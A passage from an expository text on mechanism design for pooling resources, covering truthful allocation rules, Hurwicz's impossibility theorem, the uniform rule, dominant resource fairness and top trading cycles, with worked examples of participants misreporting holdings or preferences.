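Serving larger contributors first makes exaggeration more tempting, and exaggeration does not always cause a shortage that would reveal it. Suppose there are 10 public processors, Ana brings 8 graphics chips and Ben brings 7. Each job needs one processor and one chip, and Ana and Ben each have 7 jobs to run. Ana goes first and runs all 7 of her jobs, which leaves processors for only 3 of Ben's. If Ben claims to have 9 chips, he goes first and runs all 7 of his. The 10 jobs need only 10 of the 15 real chips,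 so the coordinator can deliver everything it promised and would have to inspect the chips to detect the lie.

### Routing downloads through other users

Liu and colleagues apply both reductions to a computer network whose users help one another download files. They had encountered the problem at Xunyou, an online gaming platform that routes traffic around congestion between internet providers. *Mechanism Design for Route Allocation in Multiple-commodity Network* (Liu, Liu and Tang, 2014) describes two users who each have a slow connection to the server that holds their own file and a fast connection to the server that holds the other's. Both can save time by fetching each other's file and passing it on.

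Suppose Ana and Ben each want a 120-megabyte file, and the two files are on different servers. Each can download directly from the server with their own file at 2 megabytes a second, which takes 60 seconds. Each also has a link of 10 megabytes a second to the other's server, and can take in at most 22 megabytes a second in total. If both share all their capacity, each takes in 2 megabytes a second of their own file directly, 10 through the other person, and 10 of the other's file to pass on. Each file then arrives at 12 megabytes a second and takes 10 seconds.

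The coordinator knows the links and the file sizes, but only the users know their own total capacity. If Ana reports a capacity of 10 instead of 22, she can take in 6 for herself and 4 for Ben. Ben also gets 6, 2 directly and 4 through Ana. Both downloads now take 20 seconds, so she has doubled her own waiting time.

In general, let *c* be the size of a user's file, *b* the bandwidth of its direct link and *x* the speed that the coordinator gives it. The delay is *c*/*x*, and the user's benefit is the negative of that delay. The outside option is the direct download, with a delay of *c*/*b*. (Liu and colleagues write it as the bandwidth *b* itself, but it has to be a delay before the two are comparable.)

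The max-min objective here is to minimise the longest delay. To test whether everyone can finish within *D* seconds, the coordinator looks for traffic flows that meet the following conditions.

- Each user's speed is at least *b*, so that nobody does worse than a direct download, and at least *c*/*D*.
- Each user's speed equals what arrives over its direct link plus what other users pass on to it.
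- Users pass on all the traffic they receive for others.
- The traffic entering each user, for itself and for others, does not exceed its reported capacity.
- The traffic on each link from a server does not exceed that link's bandwidth.

For any fixed *D*, these are linear equations and inequalities, so the coordinator can test whether *D* is workable with a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. To find the smallest workable *D*, the coordinator starts with the range from zero to the longest direct delay and repeatedly halves it. It then levels the speeds by giving users whose direct download would take less than *D* exactly their direct speed, and everyone else exactly *c*/*D*. A final linear program finds routes that deliver these speeds. If Cal joined Ana and Ben with a direct link of 40 megabytes a second, a file of the same size and no capacity to spare,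 he would keep his delay of 3 seconds and they would wait 10.

For the serial version, the coordinator solves one linear program per user. It maximises the first user's download speed, holds that speed fixed while maximising the second's, and so on down the order. Monotone utility holds because a user's own download passes through its own capacity. A user who hides one unit of capacity can receive one unit less of its own file, and nobody else's download changes.

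The proof relies on routes in which every user fills its direct link with its own download. Liu and colleagues show that the coordinator can always arrange such routes. These routes also help justify the assumption that hidden capacity is useless, since a full direct link has no bandwidth left for a private download.

The method depends on splitting each download across several routes. If each user must use a single route, even finding an allocation that meets all the requirements is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Liu and colleagues proved the NP-completeness by reduction from the problem of dividing a set of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

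### When participants could do better alone

Plain levelling ignores what people could do by themselves. Suppose each job needs one processor and one unit of memory. Ana owns 10 processors and 8 units of memory, so she could run 8 jobs alone. Ben owns 2 processors and 4 units of memory, so he could run 2. Together they can run 12, and an equal split gives them 6 each. Ana would lose 2 jobs by taking part, so she would stay out.

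Liu and colleagues extend the max-min reduction in three ways to cover participants with outside options. If the coordinator knows that Ana can run 8 jobs alone and Ben can run 2, it can choose among the following rules.

| Rule | Ana's jobs | Ben's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Equalise the gain over the outside option | 9 | 3 |
| Equalise the ratio to the outside option | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Maximise the lowest benefit, but leave nobody worse off than alone | 8 | 4 |

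In each case, the coordinator lowers everyone to the common gain, ratio or benefit, but under the last rule no one falls below their outside option. More resources can only raise the common level, so the original proof still holds.

These theorems require outside options that depend only on public information. The network example meets this requirement because the coordinator knows the speed of every direct link, but the example of Ana and Ben does not, since what they can do alone depends on the holdings they keep secret.

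The coordinator can instead calculate the outside options from the reports, and a variation on the proof shows that individual owners still have no reason to lie. Suppose the rule equalises gains and Ana ends up better off by hiding something. Her reported outside option is no higher than her true one, so the common gain must have risen, and everyone else is better off too. But this allocation was already feasible when Ana was honest, and it would have given everyone a gain above the highest common gain, which is a contradiction. In the example, if Ana hides 4 processors, the pool can run 8 jobs and she appears able to run 6 alone. That leaves no gain to share, so she gets 6 jobs instead of 9.

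This change weakens the protection against groups. Suppose Ben had 6 units of memory instead of 4. Honest reports would again give Ana 9 jobs and Ben 3. If Ana hid 2 units of memory, the pool could still run 12 jobs, but she would appear able to run only 6 alone. The split would then be 8 and 4, so Ben would gain from her lie. By the same argument as before, no group can hide resources in a way that makes every member better off.

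When participants can divide the proceeds freely, the coordinator can choose from other truthful rules. *Mechanism Design in Max-Flows* (Huang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) considers a network whose links belong to different owners. Each owner alone knows its link's capacity and can understate but not overstate it. Each unit of flow earns one unit of revenue, which the coordinator divides.

They first consider the *core*, the set of divisions that no group can improve on by working on its own. Suppose Ana and Ben own parallel pipes from a reservoir to a pumping station, and Cal and Dia own parallel pipes from the station to a town. Ana's pipe can carry 2 units and the others 1 each, so 2 units reach the town. Ana, Cal and Dia could deliver both units without Ben, so Ben must get nothing. Ben could deliver one unit with either Cal or Dia alone, so Cal and Dia must get 1 each, which leaves nothing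 for Ana.

If Ana reports a capacity of 1, all four pipes look the same, and the rule has to divide 2 units of revenue. If it pays Ana anything, she gains by lying. Otherwise it must pay at least one of the others, who would gain by the same lie if theirs were the larger pipe. So no rule that always chooses from the core can be truthful.

The *Shapley value* does better. It pays each owner its average contribution to the total over all the orders in which the owners could join. Hiding capacity cannot raise any of these contributions, so honesty is optimal. No owner gets less than it could earn alone. With two owners, the Shapley value gives both the same gain over what they could earn alone, so Ana and Ben would get 9 and 3 in the computing example.

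Huang and colleagues also propose a rule based on *minimal cuts*, which are sets of links that disconnect the network when removed and contain no unnecessary links. The coordinator pays each link that runs all the way from source to destination an amount equal to its capacity. It then divides the remaining revenue equally among the minimal cuts, and divides each cut's share among its links in proportion to capacity. In the pipe network, Ana's and Ben's pipes form one minimal cut and Cal's and Dia's form the other, so each pair gets 1. Ana gets 2/3 if she reports her true capacity and 1/2 if she reports 1.

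The rule rewards Ana for capacity that delivers no extra water, and it gives some groups a reason to leave. Ana, Cal and Dia together get 5/3, but they could get 2 without Ben.

### What the coordinator still has to check

If owners can use their resources without taking part, the coordinator has to make sure that participants don't keep any for private use. A department that could run its own machines before it joined the cluster can probably still run them afterwards. Unless the coordinator can prevent this, Postlewaite's theorem applies again.

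The coordinator also has to know what each participant needs. In the example with 6 jobs each, suppose Ana claims that each of her jobs takes 2 processors and 2 units of memory. The coordinator would calculate that the pool can support 4 jobs each and give Ana 8 of each resource, enough for 8 of her real jobs. Other mechanisms deal with secret needs when the coordinator knows the holdings. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) describes one for a pool of identical resources, which maximises the lowest benefit relative to holdings and leaves nobody worse off than they would be alone. If the resources belong to everyone in common, the standard choice is dominant resource fairness, which equalises users' shares of whichever resource each needs most (Lou and Luo, 2026, *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*).

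Levelling is also easy to exploit with false identities, since it gives every participant the same benefit whatever they bring. If Ana registered a fictitious colleague who brought nothing but had jobs to run, the pool of 12 jobs would give three participants 4 each, and Ana would control 8 instead of 6. Thomson found a similar weakness in rules that give every trader an equally valuable trade. Under these rules, an owner can gain by inviting an outsider and sharing holdings with them. A related trick is to register one link as two parallel links. This leaves the owner's total payment unchanged under the minimal-cut rule, but it can raise the payment under the Shapley value, from 1/30 to 2/42 in one of Huang and colleagues' examples.

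## Divisible goods: fixed exchange rates and restricted preferences

In the last two sections, participants lied about what they owned. Here the coordinator can count everyone's holdings, but only each participant knows what they want. The goods are divisible, like grain, land or processor time, so the coordinator can move any fraction of them.

Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1972 that even with two people and two goods, no rule is Pareto efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof at once. Trading at market-clearing rates meets the first two requirements, so it must sometimes reward people for misreporting their tastes, just as it rewards them for hiding goods.

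### Why every efficient rule rewards some lie

One example is enough to prove the theorem. This one adapts an argument from Cho (2013), *Impossibility Results for Parametrized Notions of Efficiency and Strategy-proofness in Exchange Economies*. Ana owns 10 apples and Ben owns 10 pears. A pear is always worth two apples to Ana, so her benefit is her number of apples plus twice her number of pears. An apple is always worth two pears to Ben, so his benefit is his number of pears plus twice his number of apples. Each starts with a benefit of 10.

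If Ana still has some apples and Ben still has some pears, both would gain by swapping. An efficient rule must therefore leave Ana with no apples or Ben with no pears.

- If it leaves Ana with no apples, she has at most 10 pears and a benefit of at most 20. Suppose she claims instead that an apple is worth 1.5 pears to her. This is still less than the 2 pears it is worth to Ben, so the rule must again take all her apples or give her all his pears. By her claimed tastes, though, her holdings are worth 15 pears, and Ben has only 10. The rule therefore has to give her all 10 pears and let her keep at least 3⅓ apples. Her true benefit is then at least 23⅓.
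- If it leaves Ben with no pears, he has at most 10 apples and a benefit of at most 20. He can claim that a pear is worth 1.5 apples to him. By the same reasoning, he ends with all 10 apples and at least 3⅓ pears, and his benefit is also at least 23⅓.

These lies work because individual rationality requires that an owner who claims to be more attached to their own goods get more in return for them or keep more of them.

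### Efficient rules that are truthful

Without individual rationality, a rule can be both efficient and truthful, for example by giving everything to Ana whatever anyone reports. Zhou (1990), in *Inefficiency of Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms in Pure Exchange Economies*, proved that with two people and any number of goods, every such rule always gives everything to the same person.

Larger groups allow a little more variety. In 1981, Mark Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein described a rule in which one participant's report determines which of the others receives all the goods. That participant gets nothing, so they have no reason to lie, and the others cannot influence the choice. Zhou conjectured that in any group, an efficient and truthful rule must have some participant who never gets anything. Kato and Ohseto (2002) found counterexamples with four or more people, in which everyone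 can receive the goods, but a single person still takes everything each time. Momi (2017), in *Efficient and strategy-proof allocation mechanisms in economies with many goods*, proved that one person must always take everything if there are at least as many goods as people, and later work showed that this condition is unnecessary.

A coordinator cannot use these rules when participants own the goods and can leave. In 2002, Shigehiro Serizawa extended Hurwicz's theorem to any number of people and goods. Serizawa and Weymark (2003), in *Efficient Strategy-Proof Exchange and Minimum Consumption Guarantees*, showed that no efficient and truthful rule can guarantee everyone a minimum amount, however small. Cho and Thomson (2023), in *Strategy-proofness in private good economies with linear preferences*, studied goods that a group owns in common. They showed that even if everyone, like Ana and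 Ben above, always values one good at a fixed number of units of another, no efficient and truthful rule always leaves people with identical tastes equally well off.

### Settling for approximate efficiency

Cho asked how much waste a coordinator would have to accept to get truthful reports, and measured waste by distance. Each allocation is a point whose coordinates are the amounts of each good that each person gets. For a number δ between 0 and 1, an allocation is *δ-efficient* if its distance from the nearest efficient allocation is at most 1 − δ times the greatest such distance for any feasible allocation. If δ is 1, the allocation must be efficient, and if δ is 0, any feasible allocation will do.

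In the fruit example, the allocation furthest from efficiency is the initial one, where nobody has traded. Ana has to give up all 10 apples or receive all 10 pears for the allocation to be efficient, but only one apple or one pear for it to be 0.1-efficient.

Cho proved that for two people and any δ above 0, no individually rational and strategy-proof rule is even δ-efficient. The proof requires the rule to work for all *linear preferences*, meaning tastes like Ana's and Ben's, in which the rate at which a person would swap one good for another never changes. The result also holds if other tastes are allowed, because the rule must then work in more cases.

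The proof shows that if a rule must move a small amount of goods, it must also move twice that amount. Suppose an apple is worth 2 pears to Ana and 4 pears to Ben, and δ is 0.1. At least one pear must change hands, because Ana would not give up a whole apple for less than 2 pears.

1. Ana could claim that an apple is worth almost 4 pears to her. The rule would still have to move at least one pear, at a rate of almost 4 pears per apple. She would give up about a quarter of an apple, which is worth half a pear to her, and so gain half a pear. Honesty must therefore give her a gain of at least half a pear.
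2. Ben could claim that an apple is worth barely more than 2 pears to him. He would get about half an apple for his pear. Half an apple is worth 2 pears to him, so he would gain one pear, and honesty must give him at least that.
3. The two gains add up to 1.5 pears. Each apple that moves from Ana to Ben creates a gain of 2 pears, so at least three quarters of an apple must move. Ana needs 2 pears in return, 1.5 to make up for the apple and 0.5 as her gain.
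4. The rule must therefore move at least 2 pears. The same argument applies whenever both people value an apple at more than one pear and Ben values it more than Ana. Starting again from 2 pears, it shows that the rule must move at least 4, then 8, then 16. But Ben has only 10.

Cho also relaxed truthfulness in a similar way. Let D be the distance from the set of bundles that Ana likes no better than the one she gets by being honest to the feasible bundle furthest from that set. Under *δ-strategy-proofness*, a lie may bring her a better bundle, but one at most (1 − δ)D from the set. Again, for two people with linear preferences, no efficient and individually rational rule satisfies this for any δ above 0.

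This second result is weaker than it looks because, as Cho acknowledges, distance poorly measures how much people gain. Suppose an apple is worth a twentieth of a pear to Ana and 20 pears to Ben, and the rule swaps all of Ana's apples for all of Ben's pears. If Ana claims that an apple is worth 15 pears to her, she gets all the pears and keeps more than 9 of her apples. She moves almost as far as she could by lying, but the apples she keeps are worth less than half a pear to her.

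*Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation* (Schummer, 1999) assumes that people will not bother to lie for a small gain, and measures that gain in units of one of the goods. It also considers two people with linear preferences. Suppose they share 10 apples and some pears, and neither can gain more than the equivalent of half an apple by lying. An efficient rule must then always give at least 9 of the apples to the same person, though the pears can all go to either person. Allowing small gains from lying thus gives the coordinator more freedom than full truthfulness does, but not enough to divide both goods fairly.

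### Why payments allow constant-factor guarantees

These results are consistent with the guarantees in the first section, where one fixed price always secured at least half of the best total value, because the two measure efficiency differently. With payments, the coordinator can add up everyone's benefit in money, including what owners get from the items they keep, and the guarantee holds only on average. Cho has no common unit for adding Ana's benefit to Ben's, so he measures the distance between allocations, and his rules must work for every pair of preferences.

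An allocation can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. If an apple is worth 2 pears to Ana and 2.02 pears to Ben, leaving all the fruit where it is gets the lowest possible score on Cho's measure but achieves more than 99 per cent of the best total value in pears. Cho's proof relies on such cases, since each lie in it makes the two people's values look almost the same, and the rule must still force them to trade.

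If everyone has plenty of pears and always values them at the same rate, pears work as money and the earlier guarantees apply. Full efficiency is still impossible, however, if the coordinator cannot add money of its own. Tierney (2019), in *On the manipulability of efficient exchange rules*, studied people who trade a divisible good for cash they already hold. Under any efficient and individually rational rule, subject to a mild technical condition, someone can gain by lying in almost all cases where market-clearing trade would leave everyone with some cash. Here "almost all" means that the exceptions form a topologically negligible set.

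### Trading at a rate fixed in advance

If the coordinator gives up efficiency, a simple procedure meets the other two requirements.

1. The coordinator announces an exchange rate before anyone reports anything, such as one apple for one pear.
2. Each person says how much they would like to swap at that rate, and in which direction.
3. If one wants pears and the other wants apples, the coordinator carries out the smaller of the two amounts. Otherwise, nobody trades.

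Suppose Ana again owns 10 apples and Ben 10 pears, but each now wants to hold 40 per cent of their wealth in apples and 60 per cent in pears. At one apple for one pear, both would like to end up with 4 apples and 6 pears. Ana therefore wants to swap 6 apples and Ben wants to swap 4 pears, so the coordinator swaps 4 apples for 4 pears. Ana ends with 6 apples and 4 pears, and Ben with 4 apples and 6 pears.

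Ben has no reason to lie, because he gets exactly what he wants. Ana would like to swap more, but asking for more than 4 changes nothing, and asking for less than 4 takes her further from the 6 she wants. This argument assumes that people become steadily better off as they approach their ideal amount, which is true of all the usual convex preferences. Neither can end up worse off than at the start, because nobody swaps more than they asked to.

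A fixed rate also removes the reason to withhold goods. Ana's report cannot affect the price, and hiding apples gets her no swap that she could not have requested openly.

A fixed exchange rate makes people miss some worthwhile trades. After the swap, Ben would still give up to one pear for another apple, and Ana would accept as little as 0.44 of a pear for one. If she gave him one more apple for 0.7 of a pear, both would be better off. The coordinator cannot add a second round at the lower rate, because Ben would then ask for fewer apples in the first round and wait for the second.

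A badly chosen rate can prevent trade altogether. Suppose an apple is always worth 2 pears to Ana and 4 to Ben. At one pear per apple, Ana will not sell. At 3 pears per apple, Ben would trade all 10 of his pears for 3⅓ apples, and each of them would gain the equivalent of 3⅓ pears. To choose a good rate, the coordinator has to guess people's tastes, perhaps from past trades or from prices elsewhere.

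Barberà and Jackson (1995) proved in *Strategy-Proof Exchange* that, under some further conditions, truthful rules for trading privately owned goods must limit people to trading in a limited number of proportions, all fixed beforehand. These conditions include treating people alike whatever their names, and not letting anyone change what others receive without changing what they receive themselves.

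One way to understand the result is to list all the bundles that Ana could get by varying her report while everyone else's stay fixed. This list does not depend on what she reports, and a truthful rule must always give her her favourite bundle on it. At a fixed rate, these bundles form a straight line from her holdings to the largest swap the others will accept.

With more people, the coordinator can fix more rates. Tierney (2021), in *Simple Social Choice Rules for Exchange*, sets out the rules for two goods and people with equal holdings. For *n* people, the coordinator lists up to *n* − 1 rates in rising order, and the number of people who want to buy determines which one applies. With three people, for example, the rate might be one pear per apple if one person wants to buy apples and two want to sell, and two pears per apple if two want to buy and one wants to sell.

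Tierney starts from a practical requirement that each person report only a finite list of numbers, since a full description of someone's tastes would take infinitely many. Together with truthfulness, individual rationality and a few milder conditions, this requirement again leaves only trading at rates set in advance.

The rate depends on how many buyers there are, not on how much each wants, so fifty people who each want one apple raise it as much as fifty who each want ten. Barberà and Jackson found that these rules waste some gains from trade however large the market becomes. John Roberts and Postlewaite showed in 1976 that under market-clearing rates, what anyone can gain by misreporting tastes shrinks towards zero as the number of traders grows. A fixed rate therefore makes most sense in small groups, where a single report can change the market-clearing rate.

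### The uniform rule: sharing out what one side wants

When more than two people trade at a fixed rate, one side usually wants to trade more than the other, and the coordinator has to decide who trades less than they want. The *uniform rule* lets everyone on the smaller side trade as much as they want and sets the same cap for everyone on the larger side. Yves Sprumont showed in 1991 that the rule is strategy-proof. It also works for a single good that people can have too much of.

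Suppose five gardeners together hold 29 strips of land on an allotment, and someone has to tend every strip. Each gardener wants enough land to grow the vegetables they need, but no more than they can weed. Each therefore has an ideal number of strips and is worse off the further they are from it in either direction.

| | Holds | Ideal | Would like to | Under the uniform rule | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
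| Ana | 10 | 4 | give up 6 | gives up 2 | 8 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 | give up 1 | gives up 1 | 5 |
| Eli | 8 | 5 | give up 3 | gives up 2 | 6 |
| Cal | 2 | 5 | take 3 | takes 3 | 5 |
| Dia | 3 | 5 | take 2 | takes 2 | 5 |

1. The coordinator compares each gardener's reported ideal with their holdings. Ana, Ben and Eli want to give up 10 strips in total, while Cal and Dia want to take only 5.
2. Cal and Dia are on the smaller side, so they get all they want.
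3. The coordinator divides those 5 strips among the three who want to give land up. An equal split would be 1⅔ each, but Ben wants to give up only 1. The other 4 strips come equally from Ana and Eli, so the cap is 2.

Ben, Cal and Dia all reach their ideal, so they have no reason to lie. Ana and Eli would like to give up more than 2 strips, but claiming a lower ideal would leave the cap where it is, and claiming a higher one could only make them give up less or even take on land. The result is also Pareto efficient because nobody has less land than they want, so any further strip that Ana or Eli gave up would make its recipient worse off. It is individually rational because everyone moves towards their ideal or stays put.

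The cap is essential for honesty. Suppose the coordinator instead let people give up land in proportion to the amounts they asked to give up. Eli, who wants to give up 3 strips, would give up 1.5 if he were honest. If he asked to give up 6, he would give up about 2.3, which is closer to what he wants.

Hurwicz's theorem does not apply to the uniform rule because the gardeners have only one good and so have no exchange rate to disagree about. Fixing the rate in the fruit market also removes that disagreement. Once the coordinator has set a rate of one pear per apple, each trader has an ideal number of swaps, just as each gardener has an ideal number of strips, and the coordinator can apply the same cap. Barberà and Jackson's rules use a fixed rate for this reason. The outcome is then efficient among trades at that rate, although people might still gain by trading at a different one.

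### Goods that people need in fixed proportions

A coordinator can also be efficient and truthful with several goods if people need them in fixed proportions. For example, a computing task might need one processor and 4 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and gain nothing from a second processor without more memory. Economists call such preferences *Leontief preferences*.

Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed *dominant resource fairness* in 2010 for sharing data centres among such users. A user's *dominant resource* is the one whose total supply is used in the largest proportion by each of their tasks. The coordinator gives all users the same share of their dominant resource and raises this share until a resource runs out.

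Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of Ana's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of Ben's needs 3 processors and 1 GB.

1. One of Ana's tasks uses 1/9 of the processors and 4/18, or 2/9, of the memory, so memory is her dominant resource. One of Ben's uses 3/9 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so processors are his.
2. For their dominant shares to be equal, Ana must run 3 tasks for every 2 of Ben's.
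3. At 3 and 2 tasks, they use 3 + 6 = 9 processors, which is all of them, and 12 + 2 = 14 GB of memory. Ana has two thirds of the memory, and Ben has two thirds of the processors.

The 4 GB left over are no use to anyone without a processor, so the allocation is efficient.

To run more than 3 tasks by misstating what her tasks need, Ana would have to receive more than 3 processors and more than 12 GB. That is more than two thirds of the memory, so the common share would also have to be more than two thirds. Ben would then receive more than 6 processors, and together they would need more than the 9 that exist. Ana therefore cannot gain by lying, and the same reasoning applies to Ben. Exaggerating needs helped in section 3 because the coordinator equalised numbers of jobs, whereas this rule equalises shares of resources.

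The rule depends on users being unable to substitute one resource for another. Suppose Ana can also run a task with 2 processors and 2 GB. Against Ben's tasks above, she gets 3 tasks if she reports 1 processor and 4 GB, and 2.25 if she reports 2 processors and 2 GB. But if each of Ben's tasks also needs 1 processor and 4 GB, the first report gives her 2.25 tasks and the second gives her 3. Her best report therefore depends on his, so she has to guess what he needs.

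### When participants own unequal amounts

Dominant resource fairness treats the cluster as common property, so it can drive away people who contribute more. Suppose Ana owns 2 of the 9 processors and 4 of the 18 GB, and Ben owns the rest. Using only their own resources, Ana could run one task and Ben could run 2⅓, if tasks can be divided. The rule still gives Ana 3 tasks and Ben 2, so Ben would be better off leaving.

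Li and Xue (2013), in *Egalitarian Division under Leontief Preferences*, showed that efficient and individually rational rules exist for redistributing privately owned resources that people need in fixed proportions. These rules do not depend on participants' names, and no group can gain by lying together about its needs.

A simple way to respect ownership is to calculate how many tasks each person could run alone, then multiply everyone's number by the same factor, as large as the resources allow. In the example the factor is 9/8, so Ana runs 1.125 tasks and Ben runs 2.625, which uses all 9 processors. Because each person here owns the same fraction of both resources, the result matches dominant resource fairness with shares weighted by ownership. Nobody does worse than they would alone, because a factor of 1 is always possible.

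The rule also works when people own different mixtures. If Ana owned 6 processors and 4 GB, and Ben owned 3 processors and 14 GB, each could run only one task alone, leaving Ana with spare processors and Ben with spare memory. Together they could run 2.25 tasks each.

This is the same as equalising the ratio to the outside option in section 3, except that the coordinator now knows what people own and asks what they need. Ana cannot gain by lying about her needs. Whatever she reports, the rule gives her at most the common factor times what she owns of each resource. To run more tasks, she would need more of whichever resource limits her when she works alone, so her lie would have to raise the factor. Ben would then also receive more of every resource, and together they would need more of a resource that had already run out.

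## One indivisible item per person: the top trading cycles procedure

Hurwicz's theorem concerns goods that people can exchange in any amount, so it does not apply when each person owns one indivisible item, such as a flat, a parking space or a work shift, and will end up with exactly one. In this case a single procedure, *top trading cycles*, is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof. Its result also lies in the core, so no group could do better by trading only among its members. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published the procedure in 1974 and credited it to David Gale.

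Suppose for now that nobody likes two items equally.

1. Each person submits a ranking of all the items.
2. The coordinator draws an arrow from each person to the owner of their favourite remaining item. If that item is their own, the arrow leads back to them.
3. Anyone who follows the arrows must eventually go round in a circle, because the number of people is finite. Everybody in such a cycle receives the item of the person their arrow leads to, and leaves with it.
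4. The coordinator repeats steps 2 and 3 with the people and items that remain.

| | Owns | Ranking of flats, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Flat 1 | 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 |
| Ben | Flat 2 | 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 |
| Cal | Flat 3 | 1, 5, 3, 4, 2 |
| Dia | Flat 4 | 5, 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| Eli | Flat 5 | 3, 2, 4, 5, 1 |

In round 1, Ana and Eli point to Cal, Ben and Cal point to Ana, and Dia points to Eli. Ana and Cal form the only cycle, so they swap flats and leave. In round 2, Ben's favourite remaining flat is Dia's (flat 4), Dia's is Eli's (flat 5) and Eli's is Ben's (flat 2), so each of them moves into that flat. Ana, Cal and Dia get their first choices, and Ben and Eli get their second.

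### Why all the guarantees hold

The procedure is individually rational because a person's item can leave only in a cycle that includes them. Until then their item is still available, so they never point to one they like less than their own.

To see that the result is in the core, suppose that a group could redistribute its own flats so that at least one member gains and none loses, compared with the procedure. Among the members who would gain, let Dia be one of the first to leave. She received her favourite of the flats that remained, so the flat she would now get must have left in an earlier cycle with its owner, who is also in the group. The owner left before anyone who gains, so the redistribution must give the owner the same flat as the procedure did. That flat belonged to the next person in the cycle, who must therefore be in the group too, and so on around the cycle. The members of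 that cycle keep all its flats among themselves, so Dia cannot get one of them, which contradicts the assumption.

Pareto efficiency is the core condition applied to the group of all participants. Alvin Roth and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1977 that when rankings are strict, the core contains only the allocation that top trading cycles produces.

Roth proved in 1982 that the procedure is strategy-proof. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022) give a shorter proof in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*. It starts from the fact that the order in which the coordinator carries out cycles does not matter. Once a cycle has formed, its members' favourites stay available until the members leave, so the cycle can wait. The coordinator can therefore put off Eli's cycle until no other cycle remains. Eli's report cannot affect the cycles carried out before his, because it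 changes only the arrow from him.

When no cycle without Eli is left, every path of arrows leads to him. Whichever remaining flat he names, the path from its owner leads back to him, so he gets that flat. His report therefore doesn't affect which flats he can choose from, and he does best to name his true favourite among them.

In the example, Ana and Cal swap first, and Eli can then have flat 2, 4 or 5. He can rank flats 3 and 2 above flat 4 without losing the chance to get it, because Dia's arrow leads to him from round 1 until he leaves.

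Charles Bird showed in 1984 that groups cannot gain by lying together either. These guarantees require that nobody owns more than one item. *On the parameterized complexity of manipulating Top Trading Cycles* (2018) shows that people who own several items can gain by misreporting.

### Why no other rule has the same properties

Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that when people may rank the items in any strict order, top trading cycles is the only rule that is individually rational, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof.

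The swap between Ana and Cal illustrates the proof. Suppose each claims to like the other's flat best and their own second. An individually rational rule must then give each of them one of those two flats, and an efficient rule must make them swap. Now suppose Ana instead reports her true ranking, which also has flat 3 on top. The rule must still give her flat 3, or she would gain by making the claim. Cal's own flat is then taken, so he must get flat 1, the only one he claims to like better. The same reasoning applies if Cal is honest and Ana makes the claim. If both are honest, each must still get their favourite, because either could get it by making the claim. The rule must therefore make this swap whatever the others report, and the argument repeats for the people who remain.

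Ma's theorem rules out some attractive trades. Suppose Ana likes Eli's flat best and Ben's second, while Eli likes Ana's best. Ben likes Cal's flat best, Cal likes Dia's and Dia likes Eli's, and all three like their own second. Top trading cycles makes Ana and Eli swap, and the others stay where they are. If Ana took Ben's flat instead, Ben, Cal and Dia would move up from their second choice to their first, Eli would still get Ana's flat, and only Ana would be worse off, with her second choice. A truthful rule cannot choose this trade if Ana is free to claim that her own flat is her second choice, because the rule would have to give her Eli's flat if she did.

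The coordinator may know that nobody would make such a claim. In *TTC Domains*, Goel and Tamura (2025) found exactly which restrictions on preferences allow rules other than top trading cycles to have the three properties. Top trading cycles remains the only such rule if, within every set of items, any two that can each be somebody's favourite can also be somebody's top two, in either order. This condition still holds if everyone agrees that certain items are better than others, as patients might about kidneys from younger donors. It fails if flats differ only in their floor and people like a floor less the further it is from their ideal, because somebody whose favourite is the fifth floor would not rank the ground floor second. Whenever the condition fails, Goel and Tamura construct another rule with the three properties that carries out some of the longer trades.

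Identical items also leave room for other rules. *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (Klaus, 2026) constructs one for five people, three with flats of one type and two with flats of another. The uniqueness proof fails here because it relies on people reporting that they prefer one flat to another, which they cannot do when the flats are identical.

The uniqueness result does survive much weaker requirements. Özgün Ekici showed in 2024 that efficiency need only mean that no two people would both gain by swapping what they receive. Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Minimally rational reallocation of objects*, replace both individual rationality and efficiency with three conditions:

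- People whose favourite item is their own keep it.
- Two people who like each other's items best swap them.
- If Ana's second choice belongs to someone who likes Ana's item best, either Ana gets her first choice or the two swap.

Top trading cycles may need a cycle that includes every owner, so no truthful rule can meet these conditions if the coordinator limits cycles to fewer people, as organisers of kidney exchanges often must. Suppose Ana ranks Ben's flat first and Cal's second, Ben ranks Cal's first and Ana's second, and Cal ranks Ana's first and Ben's second. A three-way trade gives everyone their favourite. If only two people can trade and Ana and Ben swap, Ben and Cal would both prefer to swap with each other. The same problem arises whichever pair trades.

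The truthfulness requirement can also be weakened. *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Assignment Rules* (Donthu, Roy and colleagues, 2025) allows lotteries and rules out only lies that make a person more likely to get their favourite item. Top trading cycles is still the only rule that meets this requirement and suitable versions of the other two properties. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, 2026) considers people who judge a report only by its best and worst possible results. Ruling out lies that look profitable to such individuals barely narrows the choice of rules, but doing the same for groups leaves only top trading cycles, if the rule must also be individually rational and leave no two people who would both gain by swapping what they receive.

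### Swapping items before the procedure runs

Two owners may also swap items privately before taking part, but they can never both gain by doing so. Cycles that include neither of them form whether or not they swap. Without the swap, whichever of the two leaves first gets their favourite of the items left after these cycles, and swapping cannot bring back items that are already gone. Fujinaka and Wakayama proved in 2018 that Ma's theorem still holds if this protection against private swaps replaces Pareto efficiency.

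But one of the two can gain while the other loses nothing. Suppose Ana likes Dia's flat best, and Dia likes Ana's best and Ben's second. Ben likes Cal's flat best, and Cal likes Ana's best and his own second. Without a private swap, Ana and Dia trade, and Ben and Cal keep what they have. If Ana and Ben swap beforehand, Ben holds the flat that Cal wants and trades it for Cal's. Ana then trades Ben's old flat for Dia's, so she still gets her favourite. Ben gains at Dia's expense, and Ana might agree to the swap as a favour to him.

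### Newcomers, ties and limits on who may hold what

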